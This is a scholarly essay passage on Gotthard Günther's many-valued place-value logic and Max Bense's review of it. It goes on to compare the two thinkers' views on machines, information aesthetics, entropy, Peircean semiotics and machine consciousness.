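According to Bense's 1980 afterword, Günther later presented his system as a place-value logic in a 1958 paper. He had already used the term "place values" in the second part of *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, at least in the 1963 edition, so the 1958 paper probably developed an idea he already had.

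Generalising the theory in 1960 led him to functions he called transjunctions, which he developed at length in 1962. "And" and "or" accept the pair of values they receive and return one of them, whereas a transjunction rejects the pair and returns a third value. Given I and R, for example, it can return D. Similarly, a judge asked whether the accused is guilty or not guilty may rule that the court has no jurisdiction.

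If a function can assign to each of the three pairs either one of its members or the remaining value, there are 27 possibilities instead of eight, and 19 of them reject at least one pair. Rejection suits Günther's purpose much better than the circle does. Someone who reflects on an alternative steps back from it, and a function that assigns D to the pair I and R represents that step.

In 1967 Günther went further with kenograms, empty places into which one can insert values. Across the four combinations of true and false, "p and q" is true once and then false three times, while "not both p and q" is false once and then true three times. Without the values, both have the same pattern, one mark followed by three of another kind. Four places allow fifteen such patterns. Eight of them need at most two values, and the other seven need three or four, so they never occur in two-valued logic. Günther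 could study the patterns without first deciding what the values mean. From 1971 he tried to build an arithmetic on this basis.

### Bense's review of 1960

In *Grundlagenforschung und Existenzbestimmung*, his review of Günther for *Merkur*, Bense (1960) put this logic to a broader use. He saw two main tasks for philosophy in a technical civilisation. One is to study the foundations of the sciences, because such a civilisation depends on their being free of contradiction. The other is to clarify what human existence is, because people now live in a world they have made and must answer for. Bense thought philosophy could not leave these tasks separate for long, and he counted Günther among the very few modern philosophers who had begun to join them.

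In Bense's account, Günther joined them by going back to Kant's distinction between formal and transcendental logic. Formal logic is a "logic for world" and deals with what we think. Transcendental logic deals with how thinking works, and so with the self that thinks. Günther wanted to describe transcendental logic as a technique with definite procedures, whereas the German idealists had mostly described it in words.

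Bense first explained the third value as something like "possible" or "undetermined", which is Łukasiewicz's reading. But he then praised Günther for reinterpreting three-valued logic as two-valued logic three times over, a step he called "highly ingenious". He compared it to decimal notation, where a digit counts ones, tens or hundreds depending on its place. The comparison works well for the eight functions. Each has three places, one for each pair of values, and each place holds either "and" or "or", just as each place of a three-digit binary number holds 0 or 1.

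The review swaps the dates of two books, giving 1957 for *Idee und Grundriß* and 1959 for *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*. Bense evidently knew better, since he also wrote that *Idee und Grundriß* had come out at the end of the previous year. A printer or copyist may have made the mistake.

Bense made a more serious mistake in his account of Kurt Gödel and the American logician Alonzo Church. He wrote that in the 1930s they had proved that one can always construct contradictions in a theory, and that every theory contains undecidable statements. He called this an intellectual catastrophe for the philosophy of foundations and credited Günther with developing the first way to escape it.

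Gödel did not prove that contradictions are always possible. His first incompleteness theorem, in the stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any formal system that is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has proofs that a computer can check. Every such system has an arithmetical statement that one can neither prove nor disprove in it. By the second theorem, one cannot prove the consistency of such a system within the system itself. Perhaps Bense had this in mind, but being unable to prove that there are no contradictions does not mean that one can produce one. His two claims also contradict each other, because in a classical system with a contradiction one can prove every statement, so none is undecidable.

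Church proved that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every formula of predicate logic, whether it is provable. Neither this result nor Gödel's applies to every theory. Tarski, for example, gave a complete and decidable system of elementary geometry. Schmitz had criticised Günther for similarly exaggerating Gödel's result, as if it held for every logical system. Yet according to Kronthaler, Günther had worked out much of his logic in a lively correspondence with Gödel.

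Adding truth values does not provide the escape that Bense hoped for. If someone turns Günther's logic into a formal system whose proofs a computer can check, the computer can also list all its theorems by going through every string of symbols and keeping the conclusions of those that are proofs. This works whether the logic has two values, three or a hundred.

But no computer can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else. We can translate "this program will eventually stop" into a statement about numbers, and either that statement or its negation is true. If a computer could produce such a list, we could find out whether the program stops by waiting for one of the two to appear. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question for all programs. So the theorems of Günther's system, like those of any other, must either leave out some truth of arithmetic or include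 a falsehood. Giving the missing statements the value D would not help, because if a program never stops, the statement that it never stops is true whatever value the system assigns to it.

Günther could avoid this conclusion only by giving up proofs that a computer can check, and he had strong reasons to keep them. Schmitz quotes his "unbreakable principle" of accepting nothing from Hegel that logic cannot formalise. An engineer could also hardly build a machine based on his logic if no machine could apply its rules.

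Towards the end of the review, Bense claimed more modestly that place-value logic would in future clarify the difficulties that Gödel and Church had found. Becker reported that Günther meant to do this with his concept of a "surplus of reflection" and had kept the details for the second volume of *Idee und Grundriß*, which Becker was still waiting for in 1963.

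## Bense's view of machines and signs compared with Günther's

Bense had been writing about machines for more than ten years when he reviewed Günther in 1960. He had started from the practical question of how people can live in a world that consists largely of technology, whereas Günther had started from the self.

### Technical existence

In *Technische Existenz* (1949), Bense called the technical world an "irrefutable reality". The philosopher Christoph Hubig, in his speech for the Universität Stuttgart volume, explains that for Bense, technology irreversibly removes people from nature, and there is no pure human essence to recover by thinking the technology away. People must therefore make the technical world habitable, which requires a theory of how things that exist only in thought become things in the world. Bense looked for this theory in mathematics and the theory of signs.

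According to Gunzenhäuser, Bense assigned theory the role that ceremony and convention had played in older civilisations, and thought the technical world would decay if its theory did. He also wanted an ethics of technology that would add to the moral rules on what we may do by limiting which technical ideas we carry out, because a technical world can destroy itself.

By "existence" Bense meant a being that knows its own condition and works on it tirelessly to assert and understand itself. He applied the word to thinking people, not to machines, but his definition describes an activity and doesn't mention the hidden inwardness that Günther called introscendence.

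### Metatechnics and the thinking machine

Bense discussed the calculating machine in his 1951 essay on metatechnics, using an example from Galileo of one process carried out both in thought and in a device. Addition is a simple case of this. When a clerk carries a ten in her head, she performs the same step as a counter whose wheel pushes the next wheel on by one notch. The mind and the machine then share a function, though not a material. This doesn't settle whether the machine is conscious, since the clerk gets the same sum whether or not she is aware of carrying the ten.

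In a passage of the essay quoted by von Herrmann in *Einführung*, Bense also wrote that cybernetics extends technology "under the skin of the world". He said that technology could no longer be studied separately from social life, ideology and living processes, and that literature, art and music were taking on its features.

In his introduction to Couffignal's *Denkmaschinen*, Bense ranked the great calculating machines above the atomic bomb. He argued that older machines produced energy and did work, while the new ones make communication and information possible by mechanical means. Günther had made much the same distinction in 1952 between the classical machine and the "second" one. Bense expected the new machines to cause general unease, because people regard mental work as their privilege and, like Pascal, find their dignity in it. He wavered over the name "thinking machines", calling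 it perhaps a slight exaggeration in one place and saying in another that the machines deserved it "with some right".

The earliest known printing of the passage about the bomb is in the 1955 German translation of Couffignal, although Gunzenhäuser credits Bense with the insight in 1954. Wolfgang Baranowsky's *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)*, a magazine article from about 1963 that went online in 2023, apparently dates the passage to 1952, though the online copy garbles the year as "1032". This date is probably a misunderstanding of a footnote by Günther, which cites Bense's introduction but ends with "Paris 1952", the place and year of the French original. Baranowsky omits the same words from the quotation as Günther and goes on to discuss Günther's ideas, so he probably copied both the passage and the date from him.

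Günther quoted the passage at the start of *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, next to a remark by the Zurich scholar Donald Brinkmann, who thought calculating machines as revolutionary as atomic energy. Günther wrote that such judgements were still too conservative. He therefore accepted Bense's ranking and went further, but for a different reason. Bense had argued that technology was now breaking into social and mental life, while to Günther it mattered most that cybernetics called into question the ancient division of the world into spirit and matter.

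### Why Günther welcomed an aesthetics of information

In the first volume of his *Aesthetica*, Bense derived art from processes involving signs. The second, *Ästhetische Information* (1956), added information theory. Günther reviewed it in *Sein und Ästhetik* (*Texte und Zeichen*, 1957), which an online journal reissued in 2004.

More than a third of the review is about world history. Günther argued that European technology had spread to every continent, but the metaphysics that produced it had not. Anyone can repair a car without having heard of Plato. In his view, European thinkers still relied on a shared past when they explained themselves to one another, and even Heidegger's idea of the world was too "Greek". A Parsi in Bombay and a Chinese tailor in Honolulu share no such past. Günther thought Americans had found a way around this problem with Shannon's theory, which measures what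 people communicate in units that don't depend on anyone's tradition.

Günther hoped that Bense had done the same for art. According to Bense, traditional aesthetics calls things beautiful, such as the moon, a rose or a scent. Modern aesthetics applies the word to signs, so a thing becomes beautiful through the verse, picture or rhythm that someone finds for it. Günther added that every culture trains its taste on the objects around it, so an aesthetics tied to objects is always regional. One based on signs might treat Buddhist architecture, Gothic cathedrals, *The Magic Flute* and *Porgy and Bess* as variants of a single principle.

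Shannon's measure cannot fulfil this hope. The amount of information in a message depends on how probable each part of it was, and for a piece of music those probabilities depend on what the listener has heard before. A phrase that surprises a listener in Vienna may be routine to one in Madras. The number of bits in a piece therefore still depends on the regional tradition that Günther wanted to leave behind, even though the bit is the same unit everywhere.

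### The two directions of the sign process

Every sign needs a carrier, such as ink, sound or paint. Bense thought the relation between them could develop in two directions. The sign can shrink into its carrier until only a physical signal remains, as when a word repeated a hundred times starts to sound like noise. He called this naturalisation. In what he called denaturalisation, the sign absorbs its carrier until only the meaning remains, as when a reader engrossed in a novel stops noticing the print.

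Günther connected this with a conjecture by the American mathematician Warren Weaver that a process cannot have maximum information and maximum meaning at once. The older metaphysics had described a single movement in which being and thought merge until they are identical in the absolute. He concluded that if Bense was right, there were two opposite movements, and identity and difference would balance each other forever.

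Theodicy is the attempt to justify God's creation. Günther argued that as long as philosophers took the final unity of being and thought for granted, they had to explain only the beginning of the world. With two opposite movements, the end becomes a problem too. Bense called the resulting questions "counter-problems" to theodicy, and Günther summed them up as a theodicy of judgement, in contrast to the old theodicy of creation.

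Bense's example was art. A painter knows when she began a picture, but she has no rule for deciding when it is complete, so eventually she just stops. The physical world, by contrast, has no defined beginning, according to Bense, but it has a clear end in the "heat death", the state of maximum entropy in which energy is spread evenly and nothing further can happen.

The book's last sentence mentions an "ascending approach and reconciliation between consciousness and machine", which Bense called a mark of technical civilisation. Günther praised the phrase as visionary and took it to describe the history now beginning outside Europe, where technology comes first and any new culture has to grow from it.

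### The sign of entropy and other criticisms

Günther's first criticism of Bense concerned entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Bense followed Wiener, who held that information measures order and is therefore negative entropy, whereas Shannon treated information as positive entropy.

| How the notes occur | Shannon's information per note (H) | Order per note (3 − H) |
|---|---|---|
| The same note every time | 0 bits | 3 bits |
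| Four of the notes, equally often and at random | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| All eight, equally often and at random | 3 bits | 0 bits |

Wiener's information is −H. Adding the maximum, 3, avoids negative numbers without changing the ranking. Shannon's column shows how much a listener learns from the next note, and the other column shows how much of it she could have predicted. So Günther was right that the two versions don't contradict each other.

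He suspected that the difference was a matter of interpretation, and pointed out that feedback can also be positive or negative. The comparison is misleading because the sign of feedback changes what a system does, whereas reversing the sign of entropy only changes what we call information. Negative feedback keeps a room at a steady temperature, for example, while positive feedback makes a loudspeaker howl.

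The choice of measure matters more for aesthetics than Günther allowed. Bense described works of art as improbable order, but the most orderly melody in the table is one note repeated forever. A random melody would score highest on Shannon's measure, so neither number alone is a useful measure of beauty.

Bense also uses "even distribution" inconsistently. In one passage he links it with the probable states of physics, as opposed to art. In another, on art made with random elements, he lists "even distributions" beside "improbable states" as what we call aesthetic structures. Perhaps "even" means "well proportioned" in the second passage. Günther quoted both passages at length. He called the first an excellent analysis and found an entirely new concept of art in the second, but he didn't mention the inconsistency.

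Günther's second criticism was that the book lacks a theory of communication, which would explain how a theory such as Bense's can pass from one mind to another. Bense had reserved this subject for a third volume, and Günther made the criticism mildly. Yet Günther had welcomed the book as a step towards understanding between people with no common history, and that understanding would require a theory of communication.

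Finally, Günther complained that the book was too short. He considered the discussion of the counter-problems its philosophical high point, but it took up only five pages. He did not criticize Bense's basic idea, and mostly wanted to read more.

### Bense's semiotics

Bense later based his work on that of the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, who held that a sign relates three things: a means, an object and an interpretant, which is roughly the understanding the sign produces. At a crossing, the red lamp is the means, the duty to stop is the object, and the driver's understanding of that duty is the interpretant. The means can count as a sign in three ways: as a quality (the colour red), as a single event (this lamp lighting now) or as a rule (the convention about red lights).

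According to Hubig, Bense therefore used two concepts of information in his *Einführung in die informationstheoretische Ästhetik* (1969). The statistical concept describes how an artist selects signals from a stock, and the semiotic one describes how those signals become signs of something for someone. Hubig thinks Bense would have regarded a purely statistical account of art as a mathematical ideology. The semiotic concept partly fills the gap Günther noticed in 1957.

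### The afterword of 1980

By 1980 Bense was reading Günther in semiotic terms. In the afterword to Günther's essays, he borrowed Peirce's contrast between "seminary" and "laboratory" philosophy and described Günther's career as a move from the lecture room to the laboratory. He meant the years at Illinois, where Günther worked in an electrical engineering department and turned from metaphysical concepts to logical operations. This was high praise from Bense, who had wanted a philosophy with that kind of precision since the 1940s.

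Communication engineers call disturbances in a channel noise. Bense was particularly interested in the suggestion, in Günther's 1960 report on place-value logic, that noise might also occur between different levels of reflection. If a statement's meaning becomes indeterminate on the way, a third value such as "undetermined" may have to go between true and false. Bense thought that semioticians should take note, because signs transmit as well as represent, and a relation with three parts is easily disturbed. For example, the driver at the crossing may see the red lamp clearly but think it is meant for another lane.

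At a philosophy congress in 1968, Günther proposed a hierarchy of ontologies, in which the usual theory of what exists is only the first level. Bense suggested that Peircean semiotics could support this idea, because in Peircean theory a sign's level of being rises with its level as a sign. For example, a colour is only a possible quality, a lit lamp is an actual event, and a traffic rule holds for every lamp of its kind.

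The suggestion is attractive but unfinished. Peirce has only three categories, while Bense himself said that Günther's reflection can in principle repeat itself without end. A three-step scale can illustrate the first steps of an endless hierarchy, but it doesn't explain why there should be a fourth step. Bense also mentioned the mathematician Joachim Lambek's work on categories as a second possible source of support, but he did not develop that either.

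Bense agreed with Günther, but with reservations. He called it completely evident that a trans-classical logic brings a wider ontology with it, but only "insofar as" a trans-classical rationality can be reconstructed at all. He introduced his account of Günther's endlessly repeated reflection with "if I understand him correctly". He opened by warning that nobody can reconstruct another person's thought with certainty at every point, so an afterword is always partly an experiment. At the end he asked people not to meet such work only with conservative criticism or silence, but he did not say that Günther had succeeded.

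### Whether Bense thought machines could be conscious

In the texts discussed here, Bense neither affirms nor denies that a machine could be conscious. His selected writings fill four volumes, so they may contain a clearer statement. The 1980 afterword would have been a natural place for one, but it doesn't mention *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*.

Bense came closest in a playful essay about driving, *Automobile and Information* (1970). There he used Günther's vocabulary, calling the car a classical machine because it does work and a "transclassical" one because it turns the driver's data into movement. Once driving becomes a habit, he wrote, driver and car merge so far that it is "almost as if" a new kind of existence had appeared, "the consciousness-like machine". But the two stay separate, since the car is not itself a self and has one only in the driver. In 1952 Günther had similarly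 placed the robot's "I" outside the robot, in the mind of its engineer.

In the same essay Bense agreed with the American psychologist William James that consciousness is a function and not a substance, and added that it has no location. If so, it is hard to see why it should occur only in living bodies, but Bense did not draw that conclusion. In *Ästhetische Information* he had said only that machines with random elements approximately reproduce one function of consciousness, the arbitrary decision.

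Bense comes closest to setting a limit on machines when he writes about art. Koji Kusabuka, writing in the Universität Stuttgart volume, quotes a passage from the *Aesthetica* in which Bense says that works of art are in principle impossible to construct, because whatever one can construct belongs to technology. Kusabuka, who works with computer art, found this puzzling and came to believe the opposite. Bense may have meant that a procedure can produce an object but cannot guarantee that it will be art. He cannot have meant that machines have no part in art, because he was an early supporter of computer-made verse.

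### Where the two positions differ

The remaining differences appear only when one compares the texts, since neither man held them against the other.

Günther starts from the subject. He noted that cyberneticists refuse to use a psychological concept until they can show a model of it in something lifeless, and argued that they must therefore take such concepts from a subject who already has them. He treated information as a third thing between that subject and its objects. Bense's sign process does not start from a subject. Signs develop towards two ends, bare signals and pure meanings, and in 1956 he described both without first assuming a self. Later he seems to have looked for consciousness in the sign. His student Angelika Karger recalls that he set her dissertation topic in a single phrase, "sign relation as consciousness relation", which led to a study of Peirce's theory of consciousness.

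Günther hid this difference when he reviewed Bense's *Ästhetische Information* by restating the two directions of the sign process in his own terms, as movements between subject and object.

Bense's phrase about reconciliation is compatible with Günther's view that machines approach the mind endlessly without reaching it, because reconciliation does not require machines to become minds. Bense was describing how people live with machines rather than what machines are, which was Günther's subject. Since *Technische Existenz*, Bense had wanted people to feel at home among machines, and they can do so whether or not a machine ever has a self. In the phrase, Bense also mentions "approach" before reconciliation, and Günther endorsed it in the same year he published his own argument.

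They differed more clearly over Hegel. Günther regarded Hegel as a logician whose work was unfinished, and spent decades trying to supply the missing formulas. Bense mostly borrowed single ideas from Hegel and used them in new ways. Hegel had said that natural beauty is only an echo of the beauty of art, and Bense predicted that in future art would be the echo of nature. In the essay on driving, Bense called the car a seam at which being and thought collide, a "motif" from Hegel's metaphysics.

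Bense's only judgement on Günther's Hegelianism is in the afterword. He wrote that Günther's logic mediates between thought and being in a way that goes beyond Hegel, and so thoroughly that one can no longer separate different kinds of reality. In the next sentence he added that, "on the other hand", Günther also wanted many ontologies, arranged in a hierarchy. These two ideas are in tension, since a hierarchy needs levels that one can tell apart, but Bense did not discuss this further.
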